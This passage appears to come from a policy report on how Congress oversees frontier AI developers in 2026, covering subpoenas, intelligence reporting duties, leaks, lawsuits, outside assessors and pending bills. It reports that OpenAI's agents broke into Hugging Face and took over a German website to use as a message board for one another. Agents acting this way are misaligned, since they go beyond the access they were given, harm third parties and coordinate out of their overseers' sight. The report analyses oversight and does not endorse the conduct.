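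In August Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven research, including how much work AI does without human review. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind," and his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asserts that the government has no reliable way to track these abilities.

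If he was right, the executive branch had no secret knowledge of internal acceleration to hide from Congress. But the two House members' statement is good evidence only that Congress lacked this information. It is weaker evidence that the agencies lacked it, because the members would not necessarily know about a private briefing at the NSA.

### What Congress can compel

The majority party controls a committee's power to subpoena companies and agencies, because either the chairman issues the subpoena or the members vote on it, so the House Democrats' letters in August were only requests. Representative Casar and his allies also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that they needed Johnson's help to question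 the executives under oath.

If a company defies a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The executive could therefore protect a favored developer by not bringing a case. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena without the Justice Department, but that may take many months.

Congress also controls spending, so it can refuse to fund a program or require reports as a condition of funding it. The secret $9 billion request for chips and facilities gave the committees that approve intelligence spending a chance to ask which developers' models the spy agencies meant to run. This power is less useful against favors that need no new money, such as lifting an export restriction or not bringing an antitrust case.

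The intelligence committees have a further advantage because the National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities without being asked. This duty may not cover a developer's voluntary briefing. The law binds the agencies, not the company. An NSA official who listens to a company describe its own engineers' productivity is not obviously carrying out an intelligence activity, especially if the subject is the defense of computer networks. And if the developer briefs the Commerce Department or the president's science adviser instead, the briefing need not involve an intelligence agency.

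The reporting duty is even less likely to cover the favor, because an export license or an antitrust settlement is not an intelligence activity. The intelligence committees could therefore learn everything the NSA knew about a model without learning what its developer received. But if the agency used the model to spy on foreign networks, it would have a clear duty to report a significant operation. Rudd's briefing on Mythos shows that the NSA does tell the committee's leaders about important models, whether or not it believes the law requires it to.

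### Leaks, lawsuits and outside assessors

Lawmakers learned several of the year's most important facts from reporters. On September 4, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but "kept it under wraps," according to a passage quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). On August 10, Casar and his colleagues had asked the company about other incidents. The Senate was in recess when the story appeared and returned on September 14.

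Mills (2026) recounts in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats called for new restrictions in November, a day after anonymous sources told Axios about the companies' stronger unreleased models. Employees spoke up in 2026 despite fearing for their jobs, so a developer that relied on their silence would have been taking a serious risk. But these employees mostly described accidents and dangerous models, and far fewer people at a company would know about a deal with a senior official.

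State reporting laws have revealed less so far. California's SB 53 is in force, but Axios found that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those reports to the state would cover accidents but not a company's relations with the NSA. Congress has not passed a reporting law of its own, and the White House framework does not include a process for public reports.

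California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the case goes forward, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath without permission from Congress or the White House. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before much became public.

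Outside assessors can see what happens inside a company, but on terms the company sets. A letter from Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the first outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The investigators saw data from only one week. Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that METR could study only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises.

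Access has improved since then. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would get access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar arrangements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Legislators have already learned more about internal acceleration from METR's assessment of Anthropic, even with most of its best evidence redacted, than from any known briefing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

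### Blocked, delayed or provoked

The table lists the main things Congress learned in 2026 about frontier models and the government's dealings with their developers.

| Date | What Congress learned | From whom | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber | Anthropic and OpenAI, in classified briefings to House staff | Under a month after the Mythos announcement |
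| May | The same, in a live demonstration | Anthropic, to House members | Four to seven weeks after the announcement |
| June 4 | Anthropic's figures on internal acceleration | Anthropic, in public | Within weeks of the latest figures |
| June 12–16 | The export order on Anthropic | News reports | Within days, but Kessler's testimony came about a month later |
| July 21 | That OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, in public | Five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |
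| August | That the review framework was complete | The White House and leaks | The text was still unpublished in early November |
| September 4 | The takeover of a German website | Reuters | About four months |
| September 30 | Forecasts about automated research | A former OpenAI employee | No company records |
| November 24 | Stronger unreleased models that worried employees | Anonymous sources, through Axios | Unknown |

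The table includes only episodes that became public, so it is useful for comparing those but can't show how many others there were. If a similar takeover happened in October and stayed hidden for as long as the German one, Congress would not hear about it until February. A private briefing about research speed would hurt no outsider and might never become public.

Congress learned fairly quickly what the models could do, often from the developers themselves. Lawmakers have had much less success learning the terms on which companies and officials deal with each other, such as the text of the review framework, the details of Anthropic's June commitments, and the company's NSA contract. If a close relationship with the executive has limited congressional scrutiny, it has done so more for these agreements than for the technology.

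The evidence that scrutiny was delayed is stronger. Delay did the most damage in June, when the dispute over the export order lasted eighteen days and the main congressional hearing came afterward. But delay can happen without a bargain. OpenAI kept the German incident from the public, and nobody has reported that it told a security agency first. After the Hugging Face attack, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a Reuters story posted by Representative Lieu's office. Nothing in that account suggests that the White House knew long before Congress did.

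Public exposure appears to have prompted Congress's scrutiny. Within three weeks of OpenAI's July 21 announcement, members of both parties had sent their letters (Ogles and Ramirez, the five senators, Banks, and the House Democrats). On September 10, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation of OpenAI. He sent Altman 16 questions due October 1, Axios reported. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge the models' risks. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

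A visible accident with a victim provoked most of these inquiries. The export order also drew letters, but that dispute was public. Neither resembles a quiet bargain that satisfies both sides, so the surge of interest in 2026 does not show that Congress would notice one.

### The pending bills and the new Congress

As of early December, the scrutiny has produced bills but no law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

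| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Also covers internal use and the pace of AI research |

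Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican among them. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with internal acceleration. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, and the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or require human oversight of its research. But most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

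The bills would give Congress and the public more information, but they would also give the Commerce Department more to offer AI companies in a bargain. An official who can block a release or decide how fast a company may improve its models can do that company a much larger favor than Lutnick could in June.

Interest in the subject has spread beyond the committees. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November and plan to bring in developers, officials and independent experts for briefings. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a single committee of both chambers to take on automated AI research. Such a committee could also ask about the briefings, contracts and export decisions together,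 which several committees now handle separately.

The November elections will probably change investigations sooner than laws, because President Trump can veto bills but not subpoenas. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats "retake Congress" in January. Democrats will choose the House committee chairmen, so they will be able to demand records from OpenAI, rather than only send it questions as they did in August.
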